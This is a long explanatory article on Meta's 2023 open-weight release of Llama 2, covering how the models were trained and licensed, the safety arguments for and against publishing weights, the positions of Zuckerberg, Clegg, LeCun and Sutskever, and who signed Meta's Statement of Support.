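# Meta's Public Case for Openly Releasing Llama 2 in 2023

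## What did Meta release in July 2023, and why did it need a defence?

On 18 July 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Llama 2, a family of large language models that almost anyone could download, alter and build into a commercial product for free. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. OpenAI and Google led the market in 2023, and both kept their best models on their own computers and let the public use them only through a product or a paid connection. Meta argued publicly that releasing Llama 2 openly was safer and more useful than keeping it closed.

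### Weights, and what a company can do with them

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers. Software feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts the numbers slightly to make the right prediction more likely. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which are for practical purposes the same as its weights. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

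Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2*, the research paper Meta published with the models, that training the family took 3.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips, or nearly four centuries on a single chip. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald in May 2023, such training usually takes hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who receives the weights can avoid nearly all of that expense.

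After this first stage, called pretraining, a model does little more than continue whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples to change how it behaves. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a handbook for developers that came with the release, gives simple examples: a model fine-tuned on long documents paired with their summaries learns to summarise, and one fine-tuned on customer reviews marked positive or negative learns to tell them apart. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a person who has the weights can fine-tune it again to remove those refusals.

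An insurer that wants an assistant to answer questions about claims can rent a model. It then sends each question to the developer's computers, which return an answer. The insurer can guide the model with careful instructions, and some developers will fine-tune a model for a customer, but the altered copy stays on the developer's machines. The insurer cannot look inside the model or keep the version it tested after the developer retires it, and it has to trust the developer with whatever its own customers write. The developer can watch for abuse, correct a fault for every customer at once, and cut off customers who misuse the model.

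Once the insurer downloads its own copy of Llama 2, it can run the model in its own building so that no customer's letter leaves, fine-tune it on ten years of correspondence, examine its internals to find out why it gets a certain question wrong, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can also rent the computers and still control the model, because Microsoft, Meta's preferred partner for the release, let customers fine-tune and run all three sizes on its cloud service Azure. The insurer has no reason to strip out the model's refusals, but somebody else with a copy might, and Meta would have no technical means of noticing or preventing it.

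A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer, like the model the insurer rents. A model has open weights if its developer has published them for download, whatever the licence permits and whether or not the training data and code are included. Open source is a stricter term, meaning that anyone may use, study, modify and share the released work for any purpose. Many people would also require an open-source model to come with the code and data behind it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* does. Llama 2 had open weights. Meta called it open source, but this was a looser use of the term, because the licence excluded some users and some uses and Meta kept the training data private.

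### What the release contained

Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models give better answers but need more expensive machines. Each size came in a pretrained version, which developers could fine-tune themselves, and a version called Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned for conversation. Meta (2023) offered all six models free for research and commercial use through Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and other providers.

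Most of the safety work went into the chat versions. Meta first trained them on example answers that people had written or checked. It then asked people to choose the better of two answers, trained separate models to predict those choices, and used the predictions as a score for the chat models to maximise. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Touvron and colleagues report that its data included more than a million new human annotations. Meta's staff and outside contractors also red-teamed the chat versions, which means they tried to make the models misbehave to find their faults.

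Meta also trained a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, but held it back because, as Touvron and colleagues explain in a footnote, there had not been enough time to red-team it. One would expect that caution from a company that knew it could not take a model back. But Meta did publish the pretrained versions, which had none of the chat models' safety training, with advice to tune them before use. Anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without trained refusals could therefore use a pretrained version instead of removing the refusals from a chat model.

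The models were good for their time but well short of the best. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across dozens of subjects, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68.9, against 70.0 for GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and 86.4 for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. It was further behind in programming, scoring 29.9 on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, against 48.1 for GPT-3.5 and 67.0 for GPT-4. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge a "large gap" to GPT-4. They also had human raters judge the chat models' answers to about 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe replies. The models compared well with closed rivals, but they warn that Meta's own content standards probably tilted the test in Meta's favour.

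These scores, and the gap they showed between open and closed models, are now out of date. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year.

Meta released three documents with the weights, including a research paper and a Responsible Use Guide. The paper describes the fine-tuning and safety methods at length, more openly than was usual for a commercial chatbot. It describes the pretraining data only briefly, as a new mix of publicly available online sources that excludes data from Meta's own products. The guide takes developers through four stages: choosing a use for the model, fine-tuning it for that use, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving users a way to report problems. It also makes developers responsible for assessing the risks of any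 product they build on Llama 2.

The third document, Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, listed what users had to promise not to do. They could not use the model for crime, harassment, discrimination or malicious software; for activities that risk death or injury, which the policy says include warfare, weapons, illegal drugs and the running of critical infrastructure; or for deception such as fraud, disinformation, spam and passing off the model's output as a person's. They also agreed to tell their own users about any known dangers. These contract terms give Meta grounds to act against a user it catches breaking them, and the policy invites the public to report violations, but nothing in the downloaded files enforces the terms.

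### What had changed since the first Llama

Meta had released an earlier model, LLaMA, five months before. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, offered it under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, whose applications Meta approved case by case. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests by July. It had also lost control of the distribution, because somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan within days.

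Meta trained Llama 2 on 40 per cent more text than the first Llama, doubled the length of text it could take in at once, and added chat versions. The larger change was in who could use it. Businesses could now build on the model and sell the result, and members of the public had only to give contact details and accept the licence to get it.

Meta's reasoning had also changed. In February it said the restrictions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". In July it said that wide access makes models safer. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a company can learn from a first release, and Llama 2-Chat had safety training that the first Llama did not. But critics of the July release could point out that Meta itself had recently treated limited access as a safeguard.

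### Why the leading laboratories kept their weights private

OpenAI had once favoured openness. Its founders, who set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, promised to "freely collaborate" with others, and in 2019 it published the weights of a language model called GPT-2. It then published no more language-model weights for six years. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld other details as well as the weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

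Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, explained the decision the next day to James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied that "we were wrong" and predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". People have quoted the line ever since, usually without the rest of the interview, where he was more careful. He said that competition was then a more important reason than safety, because GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to make and many others wanted to make the same thing. Safety would become more important later, he said, as models grew powerful enough that someone could easily use them to cause great harm (Vincent, 2023, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*).

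Sutskever set out the argument more fully the following month in a talk at Stanford University, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). Sutskever conceded that it is bad for only a few companies to control a very powerful technology, and that openness is a remedy. Open-sourcing models is "a great thing" while they can do little, Sutskever said, but their abilities keep growing. Sutskever asked the audience to imagine a system that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and gathering the results. Somewhere on the way to such a system, Sutskever argued, models become capable enough that publishing them is plainly irresponsible. People can argue about where that point lies, and Sutskever did not say.

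The argument has force because published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a developer that discovers a dangerous use of a closed model can change the model the same day. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 survey of open-weight AI, emphasises this permanence and adds that users can get round the safeguards by fine-tuning or clever prompting. The first Llama showed the difference on a small scale. Researchers at Stanford built a chatbot on it and put a demonstration online. According to the NZ Herald, one of them got it to produce racist text and instructions for disposing of a body, and the team soon took the demonstration down. But they could do nothing about the copies of the underlying model that other people already had.

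Google took a similar position, with the same mixture of motives. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president who helped to oversee its AI research, said the company wanted to think harder about where giving away code could lead to misuse. Meanwhile, a Google engineer warned colleagues in a leaked memo that open models like Llama could cost Google and OpenAI their lead. A commercial motive does not make a safety argument false, but it made the laboratories' secrecy in 2023 poor evidence of how dangerous they thought their models were.

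Secrecy also drew criticism. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the AI company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people cannot judge where a model will fail unless they can see what it learned from. Sutskever acknowledged that there was "merit" in the idea that wider study helps to develop safeguards, and said that OpenAI gave certain research institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought that OpenAI had good reasons and that the worry about centralised power was also valid. She objected to leaving the choice to individual companies.

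Sutskever's argument did not condemn Llama 2. At Stanford he said that the models of the day, including GPT-4, which was much stronger than Llama 2, were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driving reason to keep them closed. Meta similarly limited its defence of an open approach to "today's AI models". OpenAI and Meta differed less over Llama 2 itself than over the precedent it might set and whether anyone would stop in time if later models became dangerous.

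Sutskever's forecast that everyone would come to see open release as unwise has not come true. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August the company released two models with open weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence (OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The release followed several delays for further safety testing, and OpenAI kept its most capable models closed. Its change of mind about smaller models does not settle whether open release becomes unwise past some level of capability.

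Meta made three arguments for releasing Llama 2 openly. The first was that outside scrutiny makes models safer, because people whom the developer does not employ or choose can test and study a model and find faults the developer would miss. The second was that open access speeds up innovation, because businesses and researchers who could never afford to train such a model can build on an existing one. The third was that openness prevents a few companies with closed models from controlling AI.

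## What did Zuckerberg, Clegg and LeCun argue, and where did they differ?

Three people did most of the arguing for Meta in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg was its founder and chief executive. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, was its president of global affairs and spoke for it to governments and the press. Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, the technique behind language models.

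All three supported open release, but their reasons had different implications for stronger models. Zuckerberg and Clegg defended openness for the models that existed in 2023 and said that much stronger ones might need different treatment. LeCun agreed that the 2023 models were weak, but he thought the greatest danger from AI was control by a few companies. Better models would presumably make that danger worse, so his reasons also supported releasing strong models openly.

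### What they said between May and November

LeCun argued for openness in a New York Times interview that the NZ Herald carried in May, while Meta still restricted the first Llama to approved researchers. He called the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake" and made two of Meta's three arguments. He said progress is faster in the open, citing the consumer internet, which grew on shared standards, and he asked whether people wanted a couple of powerful American companies to control every AI system. He predicted that consumers and governments would refuse to embrace AI unless it was outside the control of companies like Google and his own employer, Meta.

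In the published interview, LeCun's answer on safety was that a few people could already produce disinformation and hate speech without AI, and that social networks could stop such material from spreading. He did not argue there that outside testing makes models safer. Limiting the spread of material works better against propaganda, which does its harm when many people see it, than against instructions for a crime, which a single reader can use in private.

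In June, before Meta had announced how it would release the next Llama, Zuckerberg gave an interview to the podcast host Lex Fridman, whose audience follows technology closely. According to the transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he used all three arguments. He said a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which few organisations could afford, and he thought it would be good if many others could build state-of-the-art systems. He also said openness let Meta benefit from other people's inventions. Volunteers had rewritten the software that runs the first Llama so that the model worked on a laptop, and Meta now used far less computing to run its own copies. He said the same thing had happened after Meta published its server designs through the Open Compute Project.

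Zuckerberg argued that openness would make AI safer, just as it tends to make ordinary software more secure. More people look for holes in public code, he said, whereas a company working alone often depends on nobody finding out how its product works. He expected openness to make it easier to achieve good alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. The Decoder reported that he also told his staff that people have different interests and would need "a diverse array of AIs" to represent them.

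Clegg also made all three arguments, in a Financial Times article addressed to business readers and officials the week before the release. In passages quoted by National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*, he wrote that it was "not sustainable" to leave foundational technology with a few large corporations, and that openness gives start-ups and researchers tools they could never build themselves. Social Media Today quotes more of his argument about safety. Clegg called it a mistake to assume that releasing model weights makes a system more vulnerable, because outsiders can find problems that a company's own teams would take much longer to find. His example was BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot that researchers found they could trick into remembering misinformation. He said that BlenderBot 3 resisted the trick better as a result.

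Clegg used "openness" to mean more than publishing model weights. He also praised Meta's 22 "system cards", which explain in plain language how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people, and he called for companies to share information and stress-test their systems. A company can do all of that without letting anyone download a model, so some of his recommendations would have suited OpenAI as well as Meta.

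In its 18 July announcement, addressed mainly to developers and businesses, Meta made only the arguments about innovation and safety. It added that its own teams would learn from how others used the models. It cited React and PyTorch as precedents. Meta had developed and shared both software tools, and they had become industry standards.

The argument about control is missing from the announcement. Meta wrote of "democratizing access" but did not warn that a few companies might dominate AI. It did not explain the omission, but one possible reason is that it was launching the model with Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and would have been an odd partner for a warning about concentrated power.

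Zuckerberg's Facebook post the same day also argued that open source "drives innovation" because many more developers can build with new technology, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2023). He added that more people can then examine the software and fix its faults. Later that month he told investors to expect improvements in safety and security, according to Tech Brew's *Meta is taking a different approach to the AI race* (2023). The Llama 2 research paper, written for specialists, made a milder form of the argument about control alongside the other two. Touvron and colleagues wanted expertise to spread beyond the big technology companies and wanted smaller organisations to compete on more equal terms. They thought open release would benefit society "when done safely".

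Clegg gave interviews the next day. He told the American broadcaster NPR that an "army of experts" could follow how people used the technology, and that their inventions would end up in Meta's products (WUSF, *Meta leans on 'wisdom of crowds' in AI model release*, 2023). He admitted that Meta could not rule out fraud or disinformation, but said that models like Llama 2 could also help detect them.

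Much of what he said that day played down the model. He told Axios that Llama models were "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence, and that tests for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers had found only "very marginal" problems, which Meta could easily fix (*Meta's double-headed Llama*, 2023). On the BBC, he dismissed computer scientist Wendy Hall's comparison of open release to handing out plans for a nuclear bomb, and called current models "quite stupid" in many ways, according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023).

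LeCun faced an audience that was harder to reassure when he appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, opened by saying that releasing the weights of highly capable models helps foreign governments as well as start-ups, university researchers and hobbyists. His remarks are in the committee's official record, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

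LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told senators that sharing current technology openly was a way to start addressing two issues, safety and access. He gave the same reasons Meta had given in July. He hoped an open model would become a common standard, as the internet had in the 1990s, instead of dozens of companies each building their own. He argued that AI should not be developed "behind closed doors by a handful of companies".

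LeCun also told the committee in September that openness would give the United States an advantage. He said that if American companies opened their current tools, they could improve them faster than potential adversaries could obtain and build on them, and the leading models would reflect American values. In May he had warned against leaving AI to a couple of American companies, and now he wanted American companies to lead. Those aims are compatible if an American company publishes the basic model and people elsewhere can change it as they like. Still, the September argument might have been less reassuring to a foreign government worried about American control.

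At a London event just before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November, Clegg compared fears about AI to past panics over video games, radio and the bicycle. He complained of a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo one another with outlandish theories. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, presents this as a warning against regulating too early. In the reported remarks, Clegg made none of Meta's three arguments for openness, but he defended an assumption behind them, that AI was not yet very dangerous.

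| Date in 2023 | Speaker and occasion | Main audience | Arguments used |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | LeCun, New York Times interview | General readers | Innovation, control |
| June | Zuckerberg, Fridman podcast | People interested in technology | Scrutiny, innovation, control |
| July, the week before release | Clegg, Financial Times article | Business readers and officials | Scrutiny, innovation, control |
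| 18 July | Meta, announcement | Developers and businesses | Scrutiny, innovation |
| 18 July | Zuckerberg, Facebook post | General public | Scrutiny, innovation |
| 18 July | Touvron and colleagues, Llama 2 paper | Researchers | Scrutiny, innovation, a mild form of control |
| 19 July | Clegg, interviews | General public | Scrutiny, innovation |
| 19 September | LeCun, Senate testimony | Senators | Scrutiny, innovation, control, national advantage |
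| By 1 November | Clegg, London event | Officials and press before the summit | None directly; he attacked fears of AI |

### What "today's" models meant

In its July announcement, Meta used the word "today's" five times to limit its claim. The word also appears in the title of the "Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI", a list of endorsements that Meta (2023) published with the release. Meta evidently chose the word deliberately. It let people support the release of Llama 2 without agreeing that Meta should publish every model it might build.

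But the announcement did not explain what would make a later model too dangerous to publish, or who would decide. The word "today's" is also ambiguous, because any model a company releases in 2025 is one of today's models in 2025. A reader could take it as a promise to stop publishing models at some point or as permission to continue indefinitely.

Zuckerberg had told Fridman that the models of 2023 were basic tools, powerful in the way that databases and web servers are, and that he was confident releasing them did more good than harm. He was less sure about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said Meta would have to think much harder before releasing anything close to that, and had not decided what it would do. He saw "a good chance" that openness would still be right, but wanted to see what happened in the meantime before committing himself.

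Zuckerberg's reasons for caution and for openness both become stronger as models improve. He expected systems near superintelligence to bring new safety problems, which is a reason to hold such systems back. But Fridman asked whether building one might make Zuckerberg the most powerful man in the world, and whether the power would corrupt him. He argued for sharing it, saying the world would not be well served if a small number of organisations had the technology to themselves. He did not say which consideration should take priority.

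Zuckerberg also thought people wrongly equated intelligence with autonomy. In his analogy, the neocortex does a person's thinking but serves the simple impulses of older parts of the brain, while a virus has almost no intelligence and still does great harm by spreading. He concluded that policymakers should concentrate on how much freedom to act people give AI systems, and make progress on that before anyone gives the systems their own goals. Open weights make that freedom harder to control, because whoever downloads a model can connect it to other software and decide what it may do unsupervised.

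Clegg accepted a firmer limit. He told NPR that AI systems might one day become so powerful that "we should keep them under lock and key". Superintelligent models might be 24 months or 24 years away, he said, and governments, not the industry, should then decide whether to open them. In his Financial Times article, he had compared AI development to a climb in which everyone was still in the foothills, arguing about dangers at the top. Later advances "may necessitate a different response", he wrote, but there was time to develop safeguards. Axios adds that the article allowed for cases in which safety requires a closed model.

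Clegg, Meta's chief spokesman, made a considerable concession by giving governments the final say, though it required nothing of Meta in 2023. For the time being, he wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and to leave the technology itself alone. A government that followed this advice would have no obvious way to stop a release, and would have to change its approach before a dangerous model arrived.

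Zuckerberg and Clegg also mixed up the claim that Llama was nowhere near superintelligence with the claim that it was weaker than its rivals. Zuckerberg told Fridman that, as he understood it, the largest OpenAI and Google models had about ten times as many parameters as Llama. Clegg told Axios that Llama 2 did not belong among "frontier models", a term for highly capable models that could be dangerous. A later Meta model could match OpenAI's best and still be a long way from superintelligence, and neither man had said whether Meta should publish a model like that.

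In June, Meta dropped a plan to release Voicebox, a model that imitates human voices, because it feared that people would use it to deceive others, as WUSF noted. Voicebox was no nearer to superintelligence than Llama 2 was. Meta was evidently willing to keep a model closed because of a simple, foreseeable misuse, and it weighed the risks and benefits differently for imitated voices than for text.

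### Why LeCun thought language models were far from dangerous

LeCun's confidence about the models of 2023 came from his view of how they learn. He told the Senate that they pick up the meaning, style and grammar of a text by predicting missing words. The results had surprised even him, but he thought the models' fluency made people overestimate their intelligence. In his view, the models had limited ability to reason, and no robot could match a child at clearing the dinner table and filling the dishwasher.

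He explained the gap to TIME a few months later. Most human knowledge, he said, is never written down. People learn it from experience of the physical world, starting before they can speak, and a model that learns from text has no access to it. LeCun blamed this lack of common sense for models' stupid mistakes and confident falsehoods. If he was right, training them on more text would not be enough to produce human-level AI, and researchers would need substantially different methods. Finding those methods could take years, and until then people could keep sharing language models without giving anyone a machine that could outwit humans.

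Clegg and Zuckerberg could use this argument too, since it concerns what models can do at a given time, but it goes out of date as models improve. Language models have become much better at reasoning since 2023, and developers now connect them to tools and let them work through long tasks with little supervision. LeCun may still be right that text alone cannot teach everything a person knows, but a model can be dangerous without knowing how to do everyday physical tasks.

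LeCun had a separate reason for not fearing more intelligent systems. In early 2024 he told the TIME reporter Billy Perrigo that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People want influence over one another, he said, because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans live alone and have no such drive. He argued that AI systems would have the goals people gave them, and that it would be stupid to give them a wish to dominate, since nobody would buy the product.

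Perrigo asked what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate others gave an AI that goal. "It's my good AI against your bad AI", LeCun replied. He said that smarter, well-behaved systems would defeat the bad ones, as police and armies deal with violent people. Perrigo objected that police and armies rely on a monopoly on force, which they would not have if everybody had powerful open models. LeCun answered that American police have a legal monopoly on force even though many Americans own powerful weapons. He conceded that there were millions of ways to build bad AI, but thought the question was whether there was a way for it to go right.

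His answer holds only if defenders have better systems than attackers and can act in time. It is easier to imagine defenders succeeding against spam, which a filter can catch before anyone reads it, than against an attack that does its damage immediately.

### Did LeCun accept a limit?

In his Senate testimony, LeCun wrote that his support for openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced", and he repeated the point aloud in slightly different words. He also limited parts of his case to "current" technologies, much as Meta did with the word "today's".

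LeCun's limit differed from Clegg's. He said there was a role for both proprietary and open models, which could mean only that some companies will want to sell theirs. He did not name any ability that would make a model unfit for release or propose who should decide. *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, a notice from his own university, NYU, omits the qualification and describes him as favouring the free exchange of ideas, papers, code "and trained models".

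LeCun was less guarded when he was not testifying for Meta. That autumn he accused the heads of rival laboratories of seeking "regulatory capture", in a post copied into an online discussion called *Regulate Us!*. In March 2024 he told Fridman that he considered the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that people who want to keep AI systems under lock for security reasons were an obstacle. Eight months earlier, Clegg had used almost the same image to say that extremely powerful models should be locked away.

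Meta's "open approach" therefore covered two positions. Clegg and Zuckerberg both supported openness conditionally. Clegg thought it was right while models were weak, and that governments should decide when that changed. Zuckerberg thought it might well remain right as models improved. The argument LeCun cared about most was effectively unconditional, because a more powerful model held by a few companies gives them more control, and he relied on good AI to deal with bad AI. He never flatly said, though, that a company must publish every model it makes.

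On future models, Clegg was closer to OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever than to his colleague LeCun. Clegg and Sutskever both expected open release to become unwise eventually. LeCun disagreed with OpenAI more fundamentally, because he thought keeping strong models closed was the larger danger.

The difference affects what would count as evidence against Meta. If someone showed that a much stronger open model could help cause a disaster, Clegg could reply that he had already allowed for it, but LeCun would have to show that concentrated control was worse or that other AI systems could prevent the disaster. If Llama 2 caused no harm, that would support Clegg's judgement about the models of 2023 without establishing that LeCun was right about their successors.

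The three have since diverged in other ways. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun has left Meta and is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Clegg still recommends open models, but he told City AM that the leading ones are now all Chinese (*UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*, 2026).

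## Who signed the Statement of Support, and what do the signatures show?

The 99 signatories of the Statement of Support that Meta published with Llama 2 include professors in Kinshasa and Seoul, a government minister and both founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signatures are good evidence that informed people wanted to use the models, but poor evidence that the release was safe, because the text does not mention any danger and many signatories stood to gain.

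### What the signatories agreed to

The statement is three sentences long. In the first, the signatories support "an open innovation approach to AI". In the second, they say that responsible and open innovation gives everyone a stake in how AI develops and brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust". Only the third is about Meta's product: "Opening today's Llama models will let everyone benefit from this technology."

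The statement touches lightly on each of Meta's three arguments. The signatories mention scrutiny and innovation, and "a stake" could be a polite objection to control by a few companies. But they offer no reasoning or evidence for any of this. They say that openness brings scrutiny, which is a weaker claim than that scrutiny makes models safer. They do not mention misuse, or that Meta could never take the weights back. The statement also uses "open innovation" where Meta usually said "open source", so someone who thought the licence too restrictive to count as open source could still sign.

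CCStartup carried a launch-day report suggesting that Meta was perhaps "getting ahead of potential criticism" by publishing the statement. Later that week, TechYes' newsletter *The biggest AI release since ChatGPT* called the promise that "everyone" would benefit "a bit rich", since the licence made the very largest companies ask Meta for permission. It added that many of the signatories had close ties to Meta and Zuckerberg.

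### Who the 99 were

The list grew after Meta first published it. Brand Story Now (2023), a blog about Facebook advertising, copied it when it had 86 names, and another early copy of Meta's page has 87. Later signers include Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates, and Durga Malladi, a senior vice president at the chip maker Qualcomm.

The table sorts the signatories by the affiliations they gave, though some signatories could go in more than one row. Daniel Castaño, for example, is both a law professor in Colombia and a company founder.

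| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 32 | Trevor Darrell (Berkeley), Sham Kakade (Harvard), Vukosi Marivate (Pretoria) |
| Software companies and model hosts | 23 | Julien Chaumond (Hugging Face), Patrick Wendell (Databricks), Tobi Lutke (Shopify) |
| Investors | 19 | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Paul Graham (Y Combinator), Reid Hoffman (Greylock) |
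| Civil-society and trade bodies | 9 | Teki Akuetteh (Africa Digital Rights Hub), Muhammad Zohaib Khan (Pakistan's IT industry association) |
| Suppliers of training data | 5 | Alexandr Wang (Scale AI), Edwin Chen (Surge AI) |
| Telecoms and other companies | 5 | Xavier Niel (Iliad), Francesco Milleri (EssilorLuxottica) |
| Chip makers | 4 | Ian Buck (Nvidia), Brad McCredie (AMD), Wei Li (Intel), Durga Malladi (Qualcomm) |
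| Government | 2 | Omar Sultan Al Olama (United Arab Emirates), Laurence Liew (AI Singapore) |

Fifty-six signatories, more than half of the total, worked for companies or invested in them. Twelve of the 19 investors came from three American firms: seven from Andreessen Horowitz, including one adviser, three from Y Combinator and two from Lux Capital.

 

Outside business, a much smaller share of the signatories were American. About 14 signatories work in Africa, eight in Latin America and 16 in Asia, including the Gulf. They include computer scientists at the University of Kinshasa, a disinformation researcher at Mexico's national university and the head of CIPESA, a digital rights group in Uganda. Few institutions in these places could pay to train their own large model, so these signatories' support fits Meta's claim that open release would help people the market had left out.

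Nobody from Microsoft, Amazon or Google signed, although Microsoft and Amazon both offered Llama 2 to their cloud customers. Nobody then at OpenAI signed either, but its former head of product, Fraser Kelton, who had become an investor, did.

Three signatories were Meta directors: Marc Andreessen, Drew Houston of Dropbox and Tony Xu of the delivery company DoorDash. All three appear in the board list that Meta (2022) published when Xu joined, and Meta still listed them in February 2024. The statement gives their other jobs but not their Meta board seats. It identifies Elliot Schrage as a former Facebook vice president but does not mention that Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the programming platform Replit, had been a Facebook engineer.

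News coverage could make the support look more independent than it was. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported that "a slew of technology leaders" had signed, and named executives from Nvidia, DoorDash, Y Combinator, Zoom, IBM and Dropbox, along with Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz. DoorDash, Dropbox and Andreessen Horowitz each had a founder on Meta's board. The signatories also signed as individuals, so the signature of a director of platform engineering at IBM did not commit the company to anything.

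### What a signature is evidence of

A signature proves only that someone was willing to back a text in public. It is better evidence that the text is true if the signatory knows the subject and would lose something by being wrong. Meta's page does not state how many people the company asked or how many refused, so readers cannot tell from the list what share of experts agreed.

Many of the signatories knew the subject. Darrell and Joseph Gonzalez help run AI research groups at Berkeley, Kakade co-directs an institute at Harvard that studies intelligence, and Eric Xing is president of a university devoted to AI. They could judge whether a free model of Llama 2's quality would be useful for research. They would benefit from it themselves, but that hardly counts against them, since they were vouching for its usefulness to people like them.

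The commercial signatories had simpler reasons to welcome the release. Companies that run their own models need chips, and a week after the release Meta reported rapid adoption by chip makers such as Qualcomm. Hosting companies like Hugging Face and Together AI need models to offer their users. Scale AI, whose chief executive Alexandr Wang went to work for Meta in 2025, sells labelled data of the kind companies use for fine-tuning. Start-up investors want their companies to pay less to OpenAI.

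Signatories who expected to profit from Llama 2 could still be right about it. Chip makers would gain only if customers wanted to run the model, so their enthusiasm is some evidence of demand. But it is almost no evidence about harm, because fraud or a cyberattack would mostly hurt people other than the chip makers. Similarly, a cloud engineer's opinion of Llama 2 as a product is useful, but the engineer may know no more than anyone else about whether it could help a criminal.

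### Supporters who gave their reasons

Masad explained his support on a podcast that autumn. *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls,'* (Barr, 2023) reports that he had pointed to Meta's success in sharing its data-centre designs and asked Zuckerberg why the company did not do the same with language models. Zuckerberg "just kind of nodded his head". Masad thought the release took courage, because safety concerns made open models "a little toxic" for large companies. He also worried that nobody would replace Meta if it stopped releasing models openly. This worry is awkward for a supporter, since it means developers who wanted to escape dependence on OpenAI had come to depend on Meta.

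Two of the Andreessen Horowitz signatories gave a more sweeping reason. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) wrote that AI could "save the world" and that a thriving open-source community was essential to this. They said that hundreds of small teams were improving open models but often could not afford the computing they needed, and they announced grants from which the firm expected no financial return. Their examples of valuable work included research into security flaws and "removing censorship" from models' outputs, which, depending on the model, can mean removing refusals that its developer added for safety.

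OpenUK (2023), a nonprofit that represents Britain's open technology sector, gave the most carefully reasoned endorsement, though it is not listed on Meta's page. It adopted the statement's wording on the day of the release, with its board's unanimous support. It argued that the high cost of training had kept language models out of reach of open communities. The leak of the first Llama had shown how quickly those communities could build on a model, and the new licence let them do so legally. OpenUK also thought that Meta's acceptable use policy might influence regulators who were struggling to define appropriate uses of AI.

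OpenUK nevertheless said that nobody should officially describe Llama 2 as open source, because the licence did not meet the accepted definition. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, called the release "a fantastic step in the right direction" and played down the limit on very large companies, saying it applied only to services with more than 700 million users, or over 13.5 per cent of everyone online. OpenUK's position shows that a person could welcome the release without accepting Meta's description of it as open source. But its reasons for welcoming the release were also about access and innovation, and it did not assess what a malicious user might do with the model.

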